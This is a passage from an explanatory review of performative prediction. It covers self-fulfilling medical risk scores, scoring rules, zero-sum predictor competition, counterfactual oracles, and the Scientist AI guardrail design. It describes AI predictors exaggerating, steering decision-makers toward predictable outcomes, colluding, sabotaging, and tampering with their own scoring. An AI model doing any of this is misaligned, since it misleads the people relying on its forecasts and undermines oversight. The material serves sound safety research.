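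The *AUC*, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, is here the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the two kinds of patient now differ more. Hospital staff who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved, although one in ten patients now dies who would have lived.

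A model can also make its own targets harder to predict. Suppose it identifies people with a 30% risk of a heart attack, and an equally large group has a 10% risk. If treatment then halves the risk in the first group, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Checking calibration, or whether events happen as often as forecast, gives a better warning. In the cancer example, the model predicts 50% survival for fast tumours, but only 30% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom treatment had no effect.

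However, retraining removes this warning. A model fitted to the new records would forecast 30% for fast tumours, the hospital would still not treat them, and the forecast would be correct. The model's average quadratic score would be 0.58, higher than the 0.54 of an honest model under the old policy. This outcome is worse but easier to predict, so a developer who compared hospitals by the accuracy of their models would prefer it.

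The work is theoretical and uses no patient data. It assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model adds a single yes-or-no fact about each patient. Under these assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many treatment effects of ordinary size, and in some harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. In practice, doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for example, partly to avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile. To find out whether such a model does harm, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

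### Incentive or feedback

One way to tell an incentive from feedback is to ask whether the effect would disappear if training ignored the system's influence on its target. SimSiam's stop-gradient makes training ignore that influence, and collapse disappears. The harm from the cancer model would remain, because it comes from the hospital's treatment rule and would be the same if nobody ever updated the model.

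| System | Where the target is | What drives the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks without a stop-gradient | Inside the model | Incentive |
| Self-modelling classifiers | Inside the model | Probably an incentive, but without the control that would confirm it |
| Language models rewarded for confidence | In the model's output | Incentive, which problems with shared parameters amplify |
| Simulated recommenders | In the simulated users | Incentive under selection or long-run rewards, otherwise feedback |
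| Medical risk models | In the outside world | Feedback |

None of these experiments shows a capable forecaster choosing a worse real outcome because it is easier to predict. The clear incentives to make targets easier arise when a system produces its own targets and can change them just by changing its parameters. The medical case shows the clearest route to real harm, but the model in it doesn't choose anything. Surprise-minimizing agents did change things outside themselves, but only in games, and they weren't forecasters. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' number-prediction test did trade accuracy for predictability, but they were tiny and the outcomes were random numbers.

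## Scoring rules that do not reward a more predictable world

Under any strictly proper score, a predictor that can influence the outcome has some reason to prefer extreme fixed points and to exaggerate. Researchers have tried to remove these incentives by penalizing lies, changing the shape of the score, or subtracting a second score.

### Audits

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* assumes that someone can audit the forecaster, much as a court can demand a bank's documents to check whether it misreported a figure. The forecaster's expected penalty grows with the distance between the announced probability and the probability the event would have had without any forecast.

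Adding this penalty to a strictly proper score reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, because the audit penalty, like the error penalty, is negligible for tiny lies. Suppose again that the original chance is 70% and that each point added to the forecast raises the real chance by a quarter of a point. Without audits, the best report under the quadratic score is 80%. With an audit penalty of 4.5 times the squared distance, measured on the scale of the Brier score, the best report is 71%. With a penalty 11 times as large, it is 70.1%.

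The paper solves this by replacing the accuracy score with a fixed payment, like a human expert's salary, so that the only incentive comes from the audit, which penalizes lying. The forecaster then does best by reporting the original probability, however much influence the forecast has.

But the auditor has to know how far the report is from the original probability, and an auditor who knew that would have little need for the forecast. The paper acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The original probability can also be the wrong thing to report. In the paper's model of an election where supporters of a sure winner stay home, the audit would reward a forecast of 90% even though that forecast lowers the real chance to 64%.

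### Exponential scores

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues use their bound on the error of the best report, |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p), to design a score that leaves little room for exaggeration. They give the honest-score curve an exponential slope:

g(p) = e^(Kp)

This slope grows at a rate of K times its own value, so g(p) / g′(p) is 1/K for every forecast. If changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the real chance by at most a quarter of a point, setting K to 25 keeps the error within one point. In the example above, the best report falls from 80% to 71.3%, and the real chance is then 70.3%. If the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence, a large enough K keeps the error below any chosen level.

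The score still favours an extreme fixed point, though not necessarily the more predictable one. The honest-score curve now rises from 0% to 100%, so the predictor prefers the highest fixed point. If the fixed points were 2% and 60%, it would choose 60%, although that outcome is much less certain. In the bank example, it would choose a 90% chance of a run, or 10% if the curve were reversed. A designer who knew which fixed point was better could therefore choose a curve that favours it, but the predictor would then have a strong preference about what happens.

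Exponential scores also penalize the same error very unevenly across probabilities. With K at 25, the penalty for overstating a probability by a given amount is 148 times as large when the real chance is 70% as when it is 50%, and about 485 million times as large at 90% as at 10%. Halving the tolerated error squares these ratios. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that a model trained on such a score could be much worse at forecasting near 50% than near 67%. They also prove that for any proper score that guarantees small errors, this unevenness must grow exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

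With three or more outcomes, the approach fails. Suppose three technical formats compete, and an exponential score heavily penalizes errors in the forecast for format A. The score still only lightly penalizes misstating how the remaining probability divides between B and C. If a false forecast for B would push firms toward A, the predictor can gain from it while reporting A's chance almost correctly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper score has some weakness of this kind. When a forecast has little influence, the error a designer has to tolerate is at least roughly proportional to that influence. Exponential scores offer little help with language models, because these models choose among thousands of possible tokens at each step.

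### Forecasters who can also act

Some forecasters can act to change the outcome after making a forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks could reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch could reward sabotage.

Suppose an employee believes that a product has a 60% chance of launching. An honest forecast earns 0.52 on average under the quadratic score, but forecasting 0% and then sabotaging the launch earns 1. The company could add a bonus of 2 points whenever the product launches. The score stays proper, and the bonus is large enough that a launch never scores less than a failure, whatever the forecast.

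Shi and colleagues characterize all the proper scores that give forecasters no reason to harm the person paying them. They also find that, with n forecasters, this protection can cost on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without it. In the example, each employee who could sabotage the launch needs a separate bonus.

Points cost an AI developer nothing, so for AI the expense matters less than the need to say which outcomes are good. Scores that reward an expert for results also require this. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) describes a score that rewards the value of the result and adds a small amount for accuracy. If one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and success is worth 1 point,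 the better action is worth 0.25 points more on average. If accuracy can add at most 0.2 points, the expert can't gain by steering people to the worse action. But this score needs a safe goal, and oracles were attractive partly because nobody knew how to write one down for a powerful system.

### Subtracting a baseline

Forecasters often measure a forecast by how much it improves on a reference forecast. Subtracting the reference's score can remove the preference for predictable outcomes, leave it unchanged or make it stronger. The table compares honest forecasts at two fixed points, 30% and 98%, under the quadratic score.

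| What the designer subtracts | Result at 30% | Result at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| A constant of 0.70 | −0.12 | 0.26 |
| The score of a fixed 30% forecast | 0 | 0.92 |
| The score of a fixed 98% forecast | 0.92 | 0 |
| The score of the real probability | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a constant from the score changes both results equally, so it doesn't affect the predictor's preference. Subtracting the score of a fixed forecast r, such as a historical average, leaves an honest forecast of p with 2(p − r)² points on average. The predictor then gains by moving the world away from the fixed forecast. If the historical average is 30%, the advantage of the 98% outcome grows from 0.38 to 0.92. If the average is 98%, the predictor prefers the less predictable outcome. Markets that pay each trader for improving on the previous price create the same incentive, because a trader can't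 change a price that already exists.

Subtracting the score of the real probability works, because only the error penalty remains:

−2(p − f(p))²

All fixed points then score zero, and any exaggeration lowers the score. Boeken calls the general version of this penalty *performative divergence* and proves that it makes honest forecasts optimal wherever a correct forecast exists.

Nobody knows the real probability, but a designer can estimate the squared error from repeated outcomes under the same forecast. With two independent outcomes, Boeken's estimate is

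- (1 − p)² if the event happens both times
- p² if it happens neither time
- p² − p if it happens once

If the real chance is q, this averages exactly (p − q)². No score based on a single outcome can have that average, because for a given forecast its average is a straight line in q, whereas (p − q)² is a curve. The method could therefore suit a forecast that applies to many similar patients, but not a forecast of whether one particular bank will suffer a run.

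The repeated cases must also share any information the forecaster could have found. Suppose the earlier event, which has an 80% chance if a bill passes and a 20% chance if it fails, is repeated across different regions, half of which pass the bill. A forecast of 50% for every region then has no expected error, so the forecaster has no reason to learn how any region will vote. If the repeats all come from one region instead, the same forecast is off by 30 percentage points.

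A second predictor can supply the real probability without repeats. After the first predictor publishes its forecast, the second makes a sealed forecast that nobody reads until the event is over. The sealed forecast can't affect the event, so a proper score rewards honesty. If the second predictor knows how people react, subtracting its score from the publisher's leaves the same error penalty on average. In the bank example, publishing 100% makes the real chance 94.6%, and the publisher averages −0.006. Publishing 10%, 60% or 90% averages zero. The publisher no longer gains from predictability or exaggeration, but it has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a bank run to a 90% one.

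### Two predictors and a choice of actions

*Joint Scoring Rules* also subtracts a rival's score, but has the predictors forecast the results of each available action, and a decision-maker then uses the forecasts to choose one. A single predictor is not enough, since nobody would test its false forecasts for rejected actions. Boeken proves that this problem affects any ordinary proper score under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy outcome can beat a perfect forecast of a hard one.

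With two predictors, the method works as follows.

1. Each predictor gives a forecast for every action.
2. For each action, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best.
3. Each predictor gets an ordinary proper score for its forecast about that action, minus the other predictor's score.

Because one predictor's gain is the other's loss, the scores are *zero-sum*. (With more than two predictors, each subtracts the average of the others' scores.)

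In the earlier example, action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%, and a single predictor gains by reporting a 20% chance of success for A. The table shows the same example with two predictors and zero-sum scores based on the quadratic score.

| Predictor 1's forecasts for A and B | Predictor 2's forecasts for A and B | Action taken | Predictor 1's net score | Predictor 2's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
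| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.245 | 0.245 |

When both predictors understate A, the decision-maker takes the more predictable action, but neither predictor benefits because both raw scores rise equally. Either one could then gain 0.18 by reporting A accurately.

The main theorem is about equilibria, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. If every predictor is honest, that is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and receives honest forecasts for that action.

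The proof first shows that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. An honest predictor never does worse on average than its rivals, whichever action the decision-maker takes, so every predictor can guarantee itself at least zero. Since the scores add up to zero, nobody can average more. If false forecasts make some action look better than the best action really is, at least one predictor can report the chosen action honestly without changing the choice, and would then beat a rival who overstated it. If a predictor understates the best action, a rival can report that action honestly, get it chosen and earn a positive score. In both cases a predictor could earn more than zero, so the forecasts were not in equilibrium.

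The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and tries to maximize its own net score. It also assumes that the decision-maker follows the rule even when the forecasts conflict, and that the forecasts affect outcomes only through the chosen action. The designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good, because the decision-maker judges the forecasts directly. The paper also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can give the guarantee, and it concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

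With two predictors, a decision-maker who finds it reckless to believe only the favourable forecast can average the forecasts instead, provided they judge actions by expected value. With three or more, a single honest predictor may not be able to outweigh the others in the average, but the decision-maker can still pick one predictor at random and believe it.

### Actions that nobody takes

Forecasts for rejected actions can be wrong, but only within limits. Suppose A succeeds 50% of the time and B 40%, and one predictor puts B at 10%. Its rival could put B just above 50% and get B chosen. The rival would be off by about 10 points and the first predictor by 30, so the rival would win. Only a forecast for B between 30% and 50% prevents this. But if B's real chance is 25%, any forecast from 0% to 50% is safe, so the decision-maker learns little about clearly inferior options.

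Sometimes people need those forecasts too, for instance to train another system on them. A single predictor has a reason to be honest about every action only if the decision-maker takes each one with some probability, including any disastrous ones. With zero-sum scores, the decision-maker can get honest forecasts for a set of acceptable actions by randomizing only among them.

The list of actions also has to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence what they order there. Listing every meal separately prevents this but creates a very long list. The diner can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half to choose from, so a million meals take about 20 comparisons. The paper proves that the predictors still have no reason to lie, even though early forecasts affect later questions.

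### The intensive-care example

*Joint Scoring Rules* illustrates the problem through the example of a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and 20% with it.

No forecast is self-fulfilling here. A forecast of 90% brings extra care, which lowers the risk of death to 20%, but a forecast of 20% brings no extra care, and the risk is then 90%. A predictor trained by gradient descent would keep moving back and forth across the threshold for extra care. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, and it leaves these patients with a 90% risk of death.

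Asking one predictor for separate forecasts with and without extra care leads to the same result. If it honestly reports a 20% risk with the care and a 90% risk without it, the hospital provides the care and the predictor averages 0.68 under the quadratic score. If it instead claims that the risk with the care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care, and the predictor averages 0.82 for its accurate forecast of 90%.

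With zero-sum scores, a rival can report the 20% risk honestly. The hospital believes the more hopeful forecast and provides the care. The honest predictor then gains 1.125 points on average, and the other loses as much.

### The experiments

*Joint Scoring Rules* also tests the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences favoured actions whose forecasts looked good. The training gradient passed through the decision-maker's choice, which created an incentive for manipulation.

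Without zero-sum scores, the predictors became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. False forecasts tended to get worse, because the less accurate a forecast was, the more the predictor gained if the decision-maker avoided that action. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

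One zero-sum version trained a predictor against a frozen copy of itself. The two made identical forecasts, so any change in the outcome affected both scores equally and the influence term cancelled. This is nearly the same as a stop-gradient, so its success is little evidence about the effect of competition. Another version got two different forecasts from one model by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. This version was a better test because its forecasts could disagree, and it performed about as well.

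A second experiment began with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. The dropout version removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training with the incentive switched off, perhaps because small disagreements gave the more accurate forecast an advantage. The main results held with the Brier score, with averaged forecasts, with more than two predictors and after pretraining on historical data. These results show that zero-sum training works for small networks in an invented world, but they don't show that it would restrain a capable predictor that reasons about its rival.

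### When competition fails

If the predictors have different information, an honest mistake by one can give the other a reason to lie. Suppose action A succeeds 70% of the time and action B 60%, but Predictor 2 believes that B succeeds only 30% of the time. Predictor 1 can claim that B succeeds 71% of the time and get it chosen. Its forecast is then off by 11 percentage points and Predictor 2's by 30, so it scores 0.156, whereas honesty would score zero. The decision-maker ends up with the worse action. Predictor 1 benefits from steering the decision toward whichever action its rival understands least, which here is B, even though B's outcome is less certain than A's.

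Using copies of one model reduces such differences, and the dropout experiment suggests that small differences do little harm. *Joint Scoring Rules* does not solve the general problem.

Collusion is a risk if the predictors care about anything besides their net scores. Two predictors can't both gain points by colluding, but neither loses any. In the example with success rates of 50% and 25%, they score zero whether they both report honestly or both understate A. If each had even a slight preference for B, they would both prefer to lie together, as long as neither expected the other to gain 0.18 points by reporting honestly. Identical copies that reason acausally might have that confidence.

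Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) study forecasters who have a stake in a decision, and show that no mechanism can guarantee truthful reports from them. Reducing manipulation requires giving the reports less influence or spending more on rewards. They find that, among scoring rules, the quadratic score best limits manipulation in the worst case.

An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that averaging works with any number of predictors if groups of them can coordinate to gain points. When one predictor's lie would change the decision, the others can work together to expose it and score higher. This protection fails if all the predictors want the same bad outcome.

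Finally, forecasts can affect events without changing the decision-maker's choice. Suppose a regulator asks what will happen to a troubled bank with and without a rescue, and depositors read the answers. Even if the regulator has decided against a rescue, the chance of a run might be 10% or 90% depending on what depositors read. Two predictors could agree on either forecast, and both would score zero.

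Zero-sum scores don't prevent sabotage either. In the product-launch example, if a rival honestly forecasts 60%, an employee who forecasts 0% and then sabotages the launch finishes 0.72 points ahead.

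## Designs that take the choice of outcome away from the predictor

Zero-sum scores remove the reward for a more predictable world, but two predictors can still agree on either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run. A designer can build the system so that the predictor doesn't choose between these probabilities. The predictor can forecast a world in which nobody reads the forecast, leave the choice to separate code, or report a whole set of probabilities.

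The bank example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, allows a direct comparison. Suppose also that the chance of a run is 40% if the newspaper publishes nothing.

### Training only on hidden forecasts

A *counterfactual oracle* answers as if nobody will read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke propose training one like this:

1. The oracle makes a forecast, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
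2. Most of the time, people will. The system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then publishes the forecast.
3. Occasionally, the system hides the forecast. After the event, an automatic process scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, and the oracle receives that score as its reward.

If I is 1 when the system hides the forecast and 0 when it publishes it, the reward is

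R = I × (score of the forecast)

The oracle gets no score for a published forecast, whatever happens, so it can't gain by influencing readers, and a hidden forecast has no readers to influence. The usual guarantee for proper scores therefore applies, and the oracle's best answer is the probability of the event when nobody sees the forecast, which is 40% for the bank.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6 with no published prediction, the trained network predicted 6. Publishing that prediction raised the profit to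 7.8, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true once published.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) explains that a counterfactual oracle is trained by ordinary supervised learning on a random sample of live questions. The system picks the sample after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't tell which answers will be scored. Unlike a training set of past events, the sample includes questions whose outcomes the oracle's forecast could affect.

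Wei Dai also lists remaining problems. An oracle might forecast that a hostile group will take over the scoring, and give the answers that group would reward. Training might produce a model that would tamper with its score if it got the chance.

### What hiding forecasts costs

People can't use the hidden forecasts, and the oracle learns slowly because it trains only on those cases. If the system hides one forecast in 20, it needs 10,000 questions to get 500 training examples. The hidden cases must also produce outcomes the oracle can learn from. For example, Armstrong and O'Rorke point out that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone still tests the treatment when the forecast is hidden.

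Hospitals face the same problem when they update risk scores. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of these women develop the condition, and a score refitted to their records will underestimate the risk. The paper proposes a *holdout set* of patients who get no score, so that the hospital can use their records for the next update. As *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains, these patients can still receive every treatment, but their doctors decide without the score.

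Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost for a population of N need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3). A population 1,000 times larger would have about 100 times the total cost, or a tenth as much per person. They argue that holdout sets are often the more ethical choice, because the alternatives make the score less accurate for everyone.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that computes its answers inside a model of a world where its forecasts are hidden, so it doesn't need to hide real ones. However, the model has to be right about a situation that never occurs, so there is little chance to correct it using real outcomes.

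### Answers about a world without the forecast

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, since anyone who reads the answer knows it has been read. If the newspaper publishes 40%, the real chance of a run becomes 35.5%. That error is modest, but in the experiment with the companies, profits were 30% higher than predicted.

When a forecast is meant as a warning, it should often predict what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want the forecasts to prevent themselves from coming true. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, a score of 30% can be self-fulfilling, but it leads to milder treatment than the untreated risk of 50% would justify.

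### Repeated questions and groups of oracles

Hiding one forecast doesn't help if people get the same information another way. Hudson and Treutlein expect that users who don't get an answer to an important question will ask again, perhaps in different words. The oracle then learns from an outcome that its other answers influenced.

Suppose the newspaper asks about the bank every week, and depositors act on the last forecast they saw whenever the system hides the new one. The oracle then learns to predict how depositors react to its previous forecast. Starting from 40%, its forecasts fall to 35.5%, 30.4% and 25.0%, and approach 10%. The starting point determines where the forecasts settle, as it does in repeated retraining.

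Several oracles can do this together even if each gets the question only once. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that people will see the other's forecast but not its own. If one forecast is not a fixed point, the other oracle predicts the reaction to it, the first oracle responds to that prediction, and so on. The process can stop only at a fixed point or when the oracles run out of computing power.

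One remedy, from a comment on Wei Dai's post, is for all the oracles to use the same random draw, so that their forecasts are hidden together. Armstrong and O'Rorke similarly warn against asking a second oracle after the system has hidden the first one's answer. These precautions require cooperation, which competing companies might not manage.

Hudson and Treutlein conclude that a reliable solution would require predicting a world where nobody can build an oracle. They don't know how to train for this, and such a world might be too different from ours for the answers to be useful. They also suggest imagining a world where the oracle is replaced by a simple forecaster that always gives the same probabilities. If that forecaster always gave 50%, the oracle's answer for the bank would be 47.6%. This avoids the search for a fixed point, but the answer now depends on which simple forecaster the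 designer chooses.

### A predictor that leaves the choice to audited code

Bengio and colleagues divide their Scientist AI design into a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, the code that decides what to publish. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. The dataset separates measured facts from records that someone made a claim, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them.

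Their ban on training with the effects of deployed forecasts covers predicted and desired effects as well as observed ones. The Predictor can still estimate those effects by treating each published forecast as an *intervention*. If a newspaper normally announces 90% only when a bank is in trouble, the announcement is evidence of trouble. Asking what would happen if someone set the forecast to 90% leaves out that evidence and counts only the forecast's effect on depositors.

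For the bank, the Predictor estimates the whole response function but doesn't choose a point on it. The Scaffold looks for a forecast q such that

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks an intervention. It finds 10%, 60% and 90%, and chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. One rule that Bengio and colleagues allow is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here is 10%. If no forecast satisfies the equation exactly, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close.

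This design makes the choice of outcome visible, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are harmful. That is easy for a bank run and much harder for an election. A rule that chose the forecast with the highest expected accuracy would favor predictable outcomes again, although an auditor could see the rule in the code.

The ban can also be stated mathematically as a symmetry condition. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should make no difference to training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where any forecast that gives an upward move a probability between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry around zero can't steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally toward −5.

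The predictor can still steer the number toward zero, as the paper acknowledges. It could also announce a 75% chance of moving away from zero whenever the number isn't zero, which would make each move easier to predict than a coin toss. So this symmetry doesn't rule out a preference for predictable outcomes. Other symmetries might, but the paper doesn't establish how much protection they give. The direct ban on learning from deployment seems more dependable.

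### The safety bound

The Scaffold's only information about the bank comes from the Predictor. If the Predictor falsely estimated that every forecast below 90% would make the real chance higher than the forecast, 90% would appear to be the only fixed point. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous errors.

They start with a harmful event H, chosen by the designers, and measure risk in log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)) for a probability q. A Guardrail withholds any forecast that the Predictor expects to raise the log-odds of H by some limit or more, compared with publishing nothing. If H is a bank run, publishing 90% raises the log-odds from −0.41 to 2.20, so any limit up to 2.60 would block it. A Predictor is *dangerous* if, even behind the Guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of H by more than a second limit, which covers all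 its forecasts together. The theorem is

P(dangerous at training step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Randomly initialized Predictors can be sorted into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This follows because a limit that holds in every band also holds on average across them.

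The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. This is their illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

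It is doubtful that the 10,000 mistakes would be independent, because a single bias could produce them all. For example, a Predictor might underestimate danger whenever an outcome is easy to predict. The argument also fits a long campaign of deception better than a choice between fixed points, where one biased estimate could be enough to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues limit the argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistake.

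For C_bad, they argue that training has no signal pointing toward dangerous Predictors and could favour them only through accidental correlations. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but finding none wouldn't prove that they are rare.

The wider safety case also assumes that a perfectly honest Predictor would be safe behind the Guardrail. Checking each forecast separately doesn't guarantee this, because small risks can accumulate. If the forecasts' effects added up, a thousand forecasts that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 would increase a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%.

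Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, interactions among several Predictors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also say it doesn't show that the data are good enough for even an ideal Predictor to recognize the relevant dangers. The paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims in the dataset, but no finished method.

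### When later data record earlier forecasts

The ban on learning from deployment applies only within a training run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the outcomes of published forecasts to a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary observations. The new Predictor gets no reward for what the old one brought about, but it learns from a world the old one influenced.

Suppose the Scaffold publishes a 10% chance of a run for each of 1,000 similar banks, and about 100 of them suffer runs. If the records include the forecasts, the next Predictor can learn that publishing 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run. If the records leave them out, it may conclude that such banks have a 10% chance whatever anyone publishes. If the Scaffold had published 90% instead, leaving out the forecasts would make 90% look like a fact about the banks. An early choice of forecast could then become permanent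 even without any preference for predictability.

Even complete records contain little about forecasts that nobody published. After years of 10% forecasts, the Predictor would have few examples of what happens after a forecast of 60% or 90%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases where forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. How much this would help with banks depends on whether depositors behave like the people in those cases.

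Comparing old and new Predictors on the enlarged dataset gives the old one an advantage if the outcomes moved toward its forecasts, as in a forecasting tournament. Asking both for the chance of a run given the forecast that people actually saw would reduce that advantage.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig's oracle accounts for its readers' reactions but doesn't pick one fixed point. It reports a set of probabilities, such as "10% to 40%". A reader may narrow this to "about 20%" and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires the set C to contain exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on some part of it:

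C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any subset of C, and f(C′) is the real chance of the event when people act on C′. C′ can be empty, which means giving no answer, so C always includes the baseline (40% for the bank).

A weaker rule would require only that the real chance after announcing C lies somewhere in C. The single answers 10% and 90% would both pass. Since they don't overlap, there would be no single smallest acceptable set, and the oracle would have to choose between them. Both fail under Heitzig's rule because neither includes the baseline.

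Enlarging a set can only add to the reactions that its parts might produce. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that some set satisfies the rule and lies inside every other set that does. Only one set can meet both conditions, and the oracle reports it.

The smallest set can have gaps. In a version of the startup example with a 40% baseline, Heitzig found that it filled the range from 10% to about 26% and also included scattered points up to 40%. Requiring an interval gives a simpler answer. For the bank, with the ends rounded outward to whole percentages, the calculation is as follows:

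1. Start with the baseline of 40%.
2. Publishing 40% would make the real chance 35.5%, so extend the interval to 35%–40%.
3. Publishing 35% would make it 29.8%, so extend the interval to 29%–40%.
4. Continue in the same way. The lower end moves through 23%, 18%, 14% and 11% to 10%, where it stops.

Heitzig proves that, under two conditions, the interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by repeatedly revising the forecast, starting at the baseline. First, raising a single-number forecast must never lower the real chance, which is true of the bank from 10% to 90%. Second, announcing a range must never cause a reaction outside those that its individual values would cause. The second condition can fail if people find a vague forecast unsettling, as they do in the startup example.

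### How useful a wide set is

If a forecast has no effect on the event, the set shrinks to a single probability, so people lose no information on ordinary questions. For the bank, "10% to 40%" is still informative, but it omits the 90% fixed point, which could matter if a rumour made depositors expect a run.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. For the bank, it gives "10% to 90%", which hardly helps a depositor decide whether to withdraw money. A regulator might find the range more useful, as a sign that the outcome depends on depositors' confidence. But the regulator would need to know why the range is wide, or could easily mistake it for ignorance about the bank's finances.

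A wide set can also support cautious decisions. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use the highest probability of harm in the set and refer uncertain cases to someone else, instead of only allowing or blocking an action.

The smaller interval depends heavily on the baseline. A baseline of 59% gives 10%–59%, while 61% gives 61%–90%. A small error or bias in the predictor's estimate can therefore reverse the message. Heitzig's rule removes the choice among fixed points, but it still relies on the predictor's estimates of the baseline and the reactions. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to sets that the oracle never announces.

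### Who chooses the outcome for the bank

All three designs still affect the bank, because depositors read what the newspaper publishes. The table assumes a 40% baseline. For the sets, it also assumes that Heitzig's two conditions hold.

| Design | Published forecast | Real chance of a run | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual oracle | 40% | 35.5% | The baseline and depositors' reactions |
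| Several counterfactual oracles that respond to each other from 40% | 10% | 10% | Where the process starts |
| Scientist AI, with a rule against bank runs | 10% | 10% | The people who wrote the rule |
| Smallest interval | 10% to 40% | Between 10% and 35.5% | The baseline and how depositors read the range |
| Even-handed interval | 10% to 90% | Between 10% and 90% | How depositors read the range |

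If depositors treated "10% to 40%" as 25%, the real chance would be 19.9%. If they treated "10% to 90%" as 50%, it would be 47.6%. The oracle doesn't choose how depositors interpret a range, but a newspaper headline could influence them.

With a baseline of 70%, a single counterfactual oracle would publish 70%, and the real chance of a bank run would be 71.8%. The smallest interval would be 70% to 90%. The Scaffold would still publish 10%, because its rule ranks outcomes with fewer bank runs higher. The rules in the other designs neither favour nor discourage a run.
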